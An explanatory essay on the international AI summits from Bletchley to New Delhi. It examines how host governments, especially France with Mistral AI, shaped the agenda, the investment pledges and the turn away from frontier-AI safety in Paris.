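# AI summits hosted by countries promoting national champions

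## What are the AI summits, and how much does the host decide?

The AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and devoted it to the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland plans to hold a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The host government picks the theme, invites the guests and writes the first draft of the declaration that the others endorse at the end.

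The Bletchley summit was about AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse and from systems that escape human control. In Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, investment, computing power and wider access to AI took up much more of the official programme. France and India were both backing domestic AI companies and models at the time. This could explain the change, but that depends first on how much a host can decide.

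### The series so far

| Summit | Dates | Host | Closing text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-host | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
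| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 60 or 61 countries and regional bodies |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and organisations at first, 91 three days later |
| AI Summit, Geneva | planned for June 2027 | Switzerland | | |

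The last column needs explaining because the published counts differ. For Bletchley, the UK Government (2023) gave 28 countries plus the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, gives 27 countries, which is the same list without the UK as host. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 29 by adding the EU to the 28 countries.

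The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) prints both. Caroli's count of 11 signatories covers only the leaders' text. The ministers' list is close to the Bletchley one, but it omits Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

The signatories in Paris are harder to count. The Élysée, the French presidency, published the first list with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). That list has 73 numbered entries, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face, and names 57 different countries, with Estonia listed twice. The list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate, adds Cambodia and includes only governments and two regional bodies.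 It has 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Caroli counts 61. One late signature would account for the difference, and the Élysée said, according to the Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

The New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) quotes the Indian IT ministry's new total of 91. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* counts 89 countries and the EU, which would match the later total if it left out one of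 the two organisations.

### National champions and sovereign AI

A national champion is a domestic company that a government favours with money, contracts, publicity or diplomacy to help it compete abroad. France's is Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies and labs at the leaders' session of the first summit, in Bletchley, and Mistral was the only one that was neither American nor owned by an American company.

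Sovereign AI is a country's effort to have AI models, computing power and data under its own control. One example is BharatGen Param2, a model with 17 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that works in 22 Indian languages. Its developers launched it at the New Delhi summit with the Indian government's backing.

The two ideas overlap, since a government may back a private firm to get a model it controls. But one can exist without the other. A publicly funded model may never find a customer abroad, and a champion may depend on foreign chips and investors. A summit most obviously helps the champion, because the people it needs to meet are already attending.

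### What a declaration can do

No parliament ratifies the text that closes a summit, no court can apply it, and a government that later ignores it faces no penalty. EU officials classify such texts as "NBI", for non-binding instrument. Italy, for example, voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement but, in the same procedure, reserved its position on the statement's main project, a platform for public-interest AI, saying too few details were available. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) includes the reservation as an annex.

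Even so, governments put effort into these texts, with some reason, because a declaration can set a deadline. In Seoul, AI companies promised to write down how they would handle severe risks and to present the results in Paris. Caroli reports that many of them did write the documents. But the promise had no enforcement, and none of them presented a document at the Paris event itself.

A stronger document can also reuse the wording of a text like this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is tied to law, built on the pledges companies had made at the summits. The memo, led by a group at Oxford University, has 30 authors, including Henry de Zoete, who ran the British government's preparations for Bletchley and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul.

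Summit declarations also set precedents. Once several dozen governments have endorsed a phrase, the next host's officials must repeat it, soften it or leave it out, and people who follow these negotiations will notice which. A declaration mostly affects what other governments feel able to say afterwards and has little effect on what companies do in the short term, so it matters a great deal who drafts it.

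### The host's powers, step by step

**Becoming the host.** The series has no charter, no fixed membership and no secretariat (a permanent office to keep records and organise meetings). Velasco and colleagues call the choice of hosts ad hoc. The next two hosts after Britain were settled at Bletchley. Chambers reported that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months and France would follow with one in person. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next. The interval between summits also varies. It was six months from Bletchley to Seoul, nine from Seoul to Paris and twelve from Paris to New Delhi, and is planned to be sixteen from New Delhi to Geneva.

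There is no rota for hosting, so governments have to volunteer. That complicates any argument about cause, because a government with AI companies to show off has more reason than most to do so. Hosting has also served national positioning from the start. In 2018 a House of Lords committee heard evidence that AI investment in Britain was limited compared with that in the United States and China. It urged the country to find "a realistic role", and one suggestion, Ritchie and colleagues recount, was to convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The summit came four years late and with a different emphasis, since the Lords had wanted to discuss ethical use and thought fears of superintelligent machines were overdone.

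Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose "Action" and India "Impact". CSIS treats the French change of name as the clearest early sign of a turn toward AI adoption. The French Foreign Ministry's web page for the event, *AI Action Summit*, begins with France's standing as an AI power, including 600 specialised start-ups, two supercomputers and Albert, an AI model for civil servants, before explaining what the summit is.

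Themes matter more than names, because they tend to become the headings of the final text. The Seoul discussion had three themes, safety, innovation and inclusivity, and the ministers' statement has three main parts with those titles. India set up seven working groups, which it called chakras, and the declaration that the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published follows the same seven. A host that divides up the subject months in advance has therefore outlined the declaration before governments see any of the text. A topic that spans two themes, or fits none, starts at a disadvantage.

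France broadened its summit's scope with tracks that included the future of work, and innovation and culture. Shortly before the event, Velasco and colleagues argued that each new topic brings in companies and ministries with no particular connection to the most capable systems, and that the talks can get caught up in older disputes, such as the one over social media.

The host decides how many people to invite. According to CSIS, Britain capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France had more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Caroli judges that the larger crowd made agreement harder to reach but also suited France's aim of attracting interest and investment. A host that wants a big event for commercial or diplomatic reasons gets a vaguer text, even if nobody intends it, because more governments must be able to accept the wording.

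China took part in the first day of the Bletchley summit and endorsed the declaration, but Britain did not include it in the second day's leaders' session on the safety testing of new models. That session was limited to the EU and ten countries, including Britain. The same eleven issued the Seoul Declaration six months later, so Britain's choice of guests for one session determined who would write the main text at the next summit.

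Officials in the host government draft a text and circulate it. The sherpas, who prepare the summit as their leaders' personal representatives, then argue over it by message and video call. EU documents show that most of this ends before the summit opens. For the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, the member states began a formal written vote on 5 February, extended it twice and finished on the evening of 6 February with everyone in favour. The wording was ready, but the copy sent to delegations on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still gave the number of participating countries as "XX". For the EU's members at least, little remained to be settled in Paris.

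The New Delhi summit had a similar timetable, but it slipped. EU delegations received a revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the leaders met. The draft opens with an Indian motto, translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and a sentence saying that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Both appear unchanged in the published version. The motto is a minor example of the advantage of drafting first. Other governments have to decide which lines are worth contesting, and they usually accept one that merely irritates them.

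The host can also publish a text that doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The UK Government did this as chair with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Such a summary carries less weight than a declaration, but it lets the host give its own account of what was discussed.

The host decides who speaks, for how long, in which hall and next to whose exhibition stand. In his speech at the Grand Palais, President Emmanuel Macron told investors that France had the nuclear power stations to run their data centres. The New Delhi programme included an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors and, on the same day as the leaders' session, a round table for chief executives. None of this appears in the summit declarations, though probably more people saw it than will read them.

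Host governments save announcements for the summit, when the world's technology press is there. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, around the Bletchley summit, and ministers listed it among the summit's results in a statement to the UK Parliament. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI. India's summit week brought new Indian models and plans for more government-supplied computing power. This practice alone doesn't show that a host is promoting national champions, since Britain, the host most concerned with safety, did it too, but the hosts differed in what they chose to announce.

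A host has the most control over the parts of a summit that no other government has to sign. It can name the event, choose the speakers and time its announcements as it pleases. It has less power over the declaration, where it only has a head start on the text. The programme may therefore be much clearer evidence of a host's industrial aims than the declaration, which other governments have spent a month editing.

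### The Oxford memo's warning

Velasco and colleagues write that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. They warn that a host who sets the agenda with little input from others may get decisive results but risks serving only its own national interests. They finished writing before the Paris summit, so their warning was a prediction based on how the series works, not an assessment of what Macron did there.

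The memo favours keeping the governance of the most advanced AI at the core of the summit series, and it is presented as practical guidance for officials rather than academic research. A reader who thinks Bletchley was too narrow may discount the warning a little. But the memo's account of how the summits work is hard to discount, because de Zoete had a part in the first two and organisers of earlier summits joined the workshop behind the memo.

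They also see why the arrangement persists. A host that can shape the summit to suit itself will have its head of government lead it, which adds prestige that negotiators can use to get commitments from companies and other states. Without that freedom, the president or prime minister may lose interest. Their own remedy is for three successive hosts to plan together, which is meant to preserve some of the host's freedom and some of the leader's interest.

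They also note that the early hosts had people who knew advanced AI safety well, and that later hosts might have fewer. A summit could therefore drift away from safety even under a government with no champion to promote, because nobody on the organising team knew the subject. Anyone who blames industrial ambition for the change of agenda has to rule out this explanation too.

### What holds a host back

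The clearest limit on the host is that guests can refuse to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. A British spokesperson complained of too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. According to CSIS, the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Pineau and colleagues quote the Prime Minister's spokesperson saying that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier, under a different government.

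The refusals to sign hurt France, and Caroli writes that they dominated the news about the declaration. But France kept its 60 or so signatures, and the investment pledges did not depend on US support for the text. A refusal embarrasses the host over the non-binding declaration without affecting the summit's commercial deals.

Governments probably gain more influence by threatening not to sign a summit declaration than by actually refusing, and the most powerful governments gain the most. A small country's refusal draws little comment, but losing the American or Chinese signature looks like failure for the host, so those governments can ask for changes with some hope of getting them. Both signed India's declaration in 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out late on the Saturday, though observers had expected it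 on the Friday. The delay suggests that India was not free to publish whatever it liked on the day it had planned, although it doesn't show who asked for what.

Companies have similar leverage, because only a handful of labs build the most advanced systems and an AI summit without them would look odd. They can stay away or attend and do as they please. In Paris, the firms that had signed the safety pledges in Seoul talked about innovation and showed new products. France wanted that kind of event anyway, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether the host or the companies set the agenda.

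Work begun at earlier summits limits a host's control a little. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the full version came out shortly before the Paris summit. France could not have stopped the report, though it could decide how prominent to make it. The host does not control the side events either. About 100 took place around the Paris summit over some ten days, several of them on loss of control over frontier systems. Caroli describes researchers and civil society holding what seemed an entirely separate summit, very lively and far from the leaders.

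Last, guest governments can give up on the series. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that it had produced so little of substance that they were considering asking for no more summits and working through the UN and other existing bodies instead. The summits continued, but the series has no charter and lasts only as long as governments keep attending. A host that treats its summit too openly as a trade fair uses up some of the goodwill that later hosts will need.

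### How other rotating chairs compare

Many international bodies rotate their chair, and most of them constrain the chair more than the AI summits do. Velasco and colleagues describe several. The G7, the group of large rich democracies, has a fixed order, so each country's turn is known years ahead, though each presidency runs things with its own small team. In the G20, the previous, current and next chairs work together as a "troika". In the Council of the EU, three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme, within which each has its own priorities. The annual climate conferences, known as COPs, grew out of an existing institution, a treaty with a permanent secretariat. The AI summits began without such an institution and still don't have one.

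Political scientists have most closely studied the EU presidency, which moves to a new member state every six months. In a 2003 article on the presidency's power to shape the agenda, Jonas Tallberg distinguished three things a chair can do: introduce a new subject, give more or less weight to subjects already under discussion, or keep a subject off the agenda. He found presidencies doing all three, although the other members expect the chair to be neutral.

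Topics added by the host are easy to find in the AI series. The Paris statement records that AI and energy had come up "at a Summit for the first time", and Macron had nuclear power to advertise. Changes in emphasis show in the order and length of the themes. Exclusion is the hardest to prove, because a topic that never reached the draft leaves little trace, and a guest's objection may explain its absence as much as the host's wishes do.

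An AI summit host should be freer to bend the agenda than a country holding the EU Council presidency. That country handles laws that will bind every member state, so other governments watch it closely, and it knows that another country will take over after six months. An AI host doesn't face that prospect, and it has no secretariat to correct it or agreed programme to follow. It also meets less resistance, because a government that dislikes the result can endorse it and carry on as before.

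## What did France gain for Mistral and its AI industry at the Paris summit?

Mistral AI was less than two years old when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September with open weights, so anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines. The leading American labs mostly keep their weights private. Mistral has since sold closed models too, but open weights remain its main argument to governments and companies that don't want to depend on an American supplier.

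In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, no European technology company had ever completed a larger equity round. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. One of the two co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the private firm EQT. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes the fund as the European Commission's. The Luxembourg state invested in Mistral for the first time. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had led the previous round a year earlier. Mistral says it operates in 20 countries and supplies more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. Its current general models are Mistral Medium 3.5 and Mistral Small 4, and it also sells models for speech and for reading documents.

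The French state has close ties to Mistral but does not control it. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a shareholder and invested more money in 2026. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models. Mistral had already announced a partnership at the Paris summit with Helsing, a German defence start-up, to develop AI for European defence, according to O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand's *AI Summit For Action Day 1*.

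### The quarrel over the EU AI Act

The most serious claim about Mistral's influence on French diplomacy concerns events in 2023, before the summit, when the EU was finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the large general models that other firms adapt to many uses. Mistral was about to become one of the few European companies making such models.

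On 10 November 2023 Luca Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv, a Brussels news site, that France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for such models, and that the talks were stuck. He wrote that Mistral was driving the French resistance, with Cédric O leading its lobbying. O had been Macron's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. He now advised Mistral and held shares in it, and argued that the act could kill the company.

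O also had other routes to the government. In September 2023 the prime minister put him and Mensch on a committee to advise her on generative AI. One of its two chairs was Anne Bouverot, whom Macron later made his special envoy for the Paris summit. So the head of Mistral, its best-connected adviser and the summit's future organiser had all spent months on the same committee. Such overlap is fairly ordinary in a country with a small technology elite, but it makes the company's views hard to separate from the government's.

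Later that November the three governments argued in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, which would carry no penalties at first. Negotiators nonetheless agreed on binding rules in December. All makers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties, with heavier ones for models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. Open-weight models below that threshold got some exemptions. Macron complained within days that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent.

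Mensch disputed the account of his company's lobbying in a public statement that November, saying that people had extrapolated Mistral's position. He wrote that he supported product-safety rules for applications but objected to the act's shift toward regulating the underlying models. His statement corrects the charge that Mistral wanted no regulation, but it confirms that the company wanted what French negotiators were asking for. The French transparency authority had barred O for three years from lobbying former colleagues in government. Bertuzzi's report relied on unnamed people close to the talks and does not prove that O broke that rule.

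France might have taken this line even without Mistral. Germany, which had its own model company in Aleph Alpha, took the same position, and so did Italy, which had no comparable firm. Macron had been courting technology investors since his first term. But French ministers repeatedly gave the survival of European model makers as their reason, and in 2023 that meant Mistral more than anyone. The fairest reading is that France already leaned this way, and the new company's interests led it to oppose rules on models in particular.

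In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt cheated, because a campaign had presented Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the American giants.

In November 2026 Mistral joined Anthropic, OpenAI, the Canadian firm Cohere and several governments in a pledge that provides for independent audits before new models are released. *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026) quotes Macron saying that he would never set regulation against innovation. But a joint pledge is easier for a small lab to accept than a statute, because its larger competitors sign the same terms and nobody can fine it for breaking them.

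### What the €109 billion consisted of

Macron announced the summit's largest figure on television on 9 February 2025, the evening before it began. He said France would receive €109 billion of AI investment "in the coming years" from the United Arab Emirates, large American and Canadian funds, and French companies. He called it the French equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre programme that President Trump had just promoted, according to The News' *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit*. Both sums were pledges, and they are close per inhabitant, at roughly $1,650 in France and $1,470 in the United States.

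The table lists the largest pledges whose amounts are public, plus Amazon's and Mistral's. The Emirati and Brookfield amounts come from The News. Reuters published a fuller list on the summit's first day.

| Investor | Home country | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | UAE | up to $50 billion (about €48 billion) | a data centre on an AI campus |
| Brookfield | Canada | €20 billion | several data centres |
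| Fluidstack | United Kingdom | €10 billion | a very large computing site |
| Bpifrance | France (state) | up to €10 billion | investment in AI companies |
| Evroc | Sweden | €4 billion | data centre |
| Iliad | France | €3 billion | computing infrastructure |
| Amazon | United States | several billion euros | cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Mistral AI | France | several billion euros | its own data centre |

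The first two rows make up more than three-fifths of the total, if the Emirates spend the full amount. The total also includes money from American data-centre owners such as Digital Realty and Prologis. Nearly all of the money was for buildings, chips and power connections, most of which foreigners would own.

Little of the package was clearly public money. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand call it "both public and private" in one passage and private in another, an understandable confusion because Bpifrance is a state bank that invests alongside others. But even if Bpifrance's entire €10 billion counts as public, it is only about 9% of the total. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million of new AI investment of its own, about 0.6% of Macron's figure from the year before. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) dismisses that sum as derisory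 beside the hundreds of billions committed in the United States.

The state mostly supplied land, electricity and help with paperwork. It had picked 35 sites for data centres before the summit, and France's nuclear plants allowed it to offer plentiful, low-carbon power. The government also promised to raise the number of AI specialists trained each year from 40,000 to 100,000. Any investor can benefit from these contributions, including Mistral's competitors.

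Mistral's row in the table differs from the others because it records money the company said it would spend. Mensch announced on the same Sunday evening that Mistral would put several billion euros into a data centre in France, to "control the whole value chain, from the computer to the software". Mistral had by then raised only a little over €1 billion, so it presumably expected that week's attention to help it raise the rest. No large investor in the €109 billion announced that it was buying a stake in Mistral.

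### Le Chat on television

Mistral got publicity from President Macron, who told viewers in the television interview to download its chatbot, Le Chat, rather than OpenAI's ChatGPT. Heads of state often praise a national industry before a trade event, but they less often tell people to use a named product instead of one from a foreign company whose chief executive is about to be their guest, as OpenAI's Sam Altman was.

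Le Chat's mobile apps had come out three days before. The American technology news site TechCrunch reported that they passed a million downloads within two weeks and reached the top of Apple's free-app chart in France. We can't know how much Macron contributed to this, since the apps were new and the French press was writing about little besides AI that week. A million downloads was also small compared with ChatGPT's total. Mistral's revenue depends on companies and public bodies, so the president's endorsement probably helped it more by influencing French purchasing managers than by attracting consumers.

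At the summit, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, urged European firms to work with Mistral instead of relying on American technology, and Macron called on Europe to "buy European". But the programme also included a cultural partnership between OpenAI, the start-up Ask Mona and the Palace of Versailles. A government concerned only with protecting Mistral would probably not have let its main rival partner with Versailles. France wanted American companies to attend and invest, but it also wanted Mistral to win customers from them.

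### InvestAI

At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. According to CSIS, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies and investors, pledged €150 billion of this in private money, and the Commission was to add €50 billion. The Commission set aside €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models.

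Every member state could bid for a gigafactory, and the private €150 billion was a statement of intent by firms from all over Europe. But Mistral was one of very few European companies that trained large general models and could use computing power on that scale, so a European programme of this type would almost automatically benefit Mistral. France also had the European plan announced in Paris, alongside its own plan.

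Euronews' *L'UE lance l'initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026) reported the launch of the gigafactory initiative on 26 November 2026, more than 21 months after von der Leyen's speech. The initiative could total more than €30 billion. A company that had planned around the Paris announcement would have gone through several generations of models in the meantime.

### What the pledges had become by late 2026

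The largest project to come out of the summit is a campus at Fouju, a village of 650 people southeast of Paris. The Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip company Nvidia are backing it, at an announced cost of €50 billion. It was still a plan in June 2026. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reports that the developers expect to complete a first phase in 2028 and promise 300 to 500 jobs.

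The regional environment authority called the scale of the campus "extraordinary" and estimated that its 11 buildings would draw around 850 megawatts, as much as 200,000 typical French homes. A local environmental group objected to the 613 backup generators and 680 cooling systems, and about 100 people held a protest picnic in May. The mayor was more favourable, since his annual budget is €650,000 and the site should bring in millions of euros a year. Blot reports in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données* that opponents had filed six legal challenges by late October. None of this has stopped the project, but France had promoted itself to investors partly on how quickly they could build there.

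Mistral is one of the backers of the Fouju campus and could become one of its main users, so foreign money and the French champion are not entirely separate there. The campus is the clearest case of a summit pledge that might serve the company directly. How much of the capacity Mistral will get, and on what terms, matters more than the €50 billion.

There was some progress elsewhere. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brookfield added to its French data-centre spending in June 2026. Mistral also went ahead with its own data centre near Paris, raising $830 million of debt for it, according to a March 2026 TechCrunch report. That is well short of "several billion", but it is better evidence that something will be built than a summit announcement is, because lenders normally examine a project more closely than the people announcing it do.

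At the 2026 Choose France conference, Macron's annual event for courting foreign investors, companies promised about €93 billion across 71 projects, according to Stanciuc. SoftBank of Japan accounted for up to €75 billion, to build 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, starting with 3.1 gigawatts in the north of the country. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives a higher total for AI and data centres alone. The two totals can't cover the same set of projects, which suggests that people add these figures up loosely. Chang also reports warnings from officials and investors that limits on the electricity grid and slow approvals could delay the work.

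Choose France 2026, an ordinary investors' conference, drew pledges on a similar scale without a declaration, a plenary of heads of government or a debate about AI risks. This suggests that much of the €109 billion would probably have come to France without the AI summit too. The News had remarked in 2025 that the announcements before the Paris summit could have been mistaken for Choose France. The summit may have given France the reputation that later brought SoftBank, but cheap nuclear electricity would also explain SoftBank's decision.

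### A company or a location?

Mistral fits the definition of a national champion. Macron gave it publicity that he gave no other AI company, the armed forces gave it a contract, and French negotiators in Brussels defended a position that suited it. The case is weakest on state funding, because although Bpifrance has invested, Korean, Dutch and American investors have mattered far more to Mistral's finances. The company is also only partly French, since Samsung led its latest funding round.

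Most of the €109 billion fits a different policy, promoting France as a location for data centres. Governments have competed for factories in this way for decades. Data centres bring construction work, tax revenue and buyers for nuclear electricity, and the nationality of the owner is secondary. France presents both policies at the summit and in much the same language about sovereignty, so it is easy to mistake attracting data centres for promoting a national champion. A data centre that belongs to Amazon or an Emirati fund is on French soil and under French law, but its owners decide who can use the chips.

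The policies can also conflict. Foreign data centres compete with Mistral for grid connections, and they give its rivals computing power close to its home customers. Macron seems to recognise the problem. In November 2026 he asked for part of Europe's computing capacity to be reserved for European companies and set a target of one gigawatt by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years. Njeh reports that this would allow Mistral to stay in the competition or even go further. SoftBank alone had by then promised France five times that capacity, so Macron's request for another gigawatt on Mistral's behalf suggests that foreign-owned data centres don't give the company what it needs.

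His next summit was closer to the usual policy of promoting champions. On 2 December 2026, he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, received European leaders and eight companies at the Élysée for the Tech Creators summit. *Sommet des Tech Creators* (Élysée, 2026) lists the companies as Mistral, Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens* (Yehaiten, 2026) reports that Mistral and ASML are to create European computing capacity for advanced models, and that Airbus plans to use Mistral's AI in designing and certifying aircraft. Some 80 European companies also presented about thirty projects worth a little over €3 billion, far less than the 2025 pledges. The Élysée's projection that the industrial projects might add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035 is generous.

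In February 2025, France was promoting both Mistral and itself as a location for data centres. Nearly all the money went to the location, while Mistral got the president's recommendation. This matters for any claim that Mistral's interests shaped the summit, because a government promoting sites for data centres would have reason to want a cheerful event with many investors even if Mistral had never existed.

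## Why did safety lose its place in Paris?

France began moving its summit away from safety in the first half of 2024, when Joe Biden was president and his officials supported Britain's focus on frontier risks. On 21 May 2024 the leaders in Seoul declared that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France", according to the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The new name was in use more than five months before Donald Trump won the presidential election, so his administration can't have caused anything France had settled by May.

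| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | France agrees at Bletchley to host the next in-person summit |
| March 2024 | A French government commission publishes its AI report; Macron asks the co-chair, Anne Bouverot, to organise the summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Governments in Seoul use the name "AI Action Summit" and set themselves a task on severe risks, due before it |
| Summer 2024 | Five working groups, one per theme, hold regular meetings |
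| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on the draft statement that leaks the following week |
| 5–6 February 2025 | EU governments approve the text in a written vote |
| 7 February 2025 | The EU Council sends delegations a copy |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks; the Élysée publishes the final statement |

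The summit's five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust". AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations, says the working groups began in the summer of 2024. According to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the group on public-interest AI had been meeting since June.

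### France's position before the American election

*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment that July, said that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control. One of its main pieces of evidence was the commission's March report, which largely treated those risks as hype. The commission also suggested that other governments were using them to justify rules that would keep newcomers out and leave AI to the American companies already in the lead. Biden had ordered American providers of computing power to report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign developers down and make economic espionage easier.

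Mensch and O had sat on this body with Bouverot, so the summit's organiser heard the argument that safety rules protect the market leaders partly from the challenger with the most to gain from it. The argument may still be right, since heavy duties on model makers favour companies that can afford large compliance departments.

Pouget thought French motives went well beyond one company's interests. Macron had promoted openness in AI since 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and French governments had treated open-source software as a route to sovereignty for at least a decade. They also wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. But Pouget warned that France would have to persuade others that it wasn't just protecting its own would-be champions. He also pointed out that South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the name of its summit, so France was taking an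 existing shift further.

In 2024, then, playing down frontier risks meant disagreeing with Washington. Pouget thought France was doing so at least partly on purpose.

### Safety at the Grand Palais

Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the French state's cybersecurity agency, led the trust theme, with a group that included more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and some 30 companies. The AI Action Summit brochure described plans to work on cyberattacks, serious risks from malicious use and manipulated information, and to review the safety pledges AI companies had already made. It also announced a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would rehearse a cyber crisis. The theme therefore still covered misuse, but its description did not mention loss of control, the other main worry at Bletchley.

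Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, reports that Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for a London defence think tank, reports that delegates heard the same thing from the opening address onwards.

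Her opening words were milder. *AI action summit opens in Paris* (China Daily, 2025) quotes her as saying, "It is high time that we move from science fiction to the real world". By "the real world" she meant AI applications, and the sentence doesn't mention existential risk. She had also used "science fiction" for another purpose a few days earlier, when she told French deputies that people who try AI find a concrete tool rather than science fiction. She was willing to talk about harm as long as it was already visible. *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit* (Milmo, 2025) reports that she called AI's environmental trajectory unsustainable in the same opening speech.

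Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that talks on new security threats and on companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around Paris that the participating organisations had hurriedly booked. Bengio's International AI Safety Report was given a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh supports the Bletchley agenda and admits he had misjudged how far politics had moved, so his account reflects some disappointment. But it agrees with Caroli's account for CSIS on the frameworks. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that on the main stage Google's Sundar Pichai told delegates "the biggest risk could be missing out", and that Mensch also pushed for acceleration.

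The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* welcomed the shift from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and work. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that officials had adopted the term "AI safety" in 2023 because it could mean many things, and they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them. If so, the consensus at Bletchley was weaker than it looked, which would help explain why it broke down so easily. Even Italy, in its reservation to the Paris statement, did not raise the risks that the statement left out.

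### A close reading of the statement

AI safety seemed to Caroli to have disappeared from the official documents. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, however, the word "safety" still occurs four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. "Safe" occurs twice, each time in a string of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". "Risks" occurs once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity, which mostly means disinformation. The text contains nothing about frontier models, misuse or loss of control.

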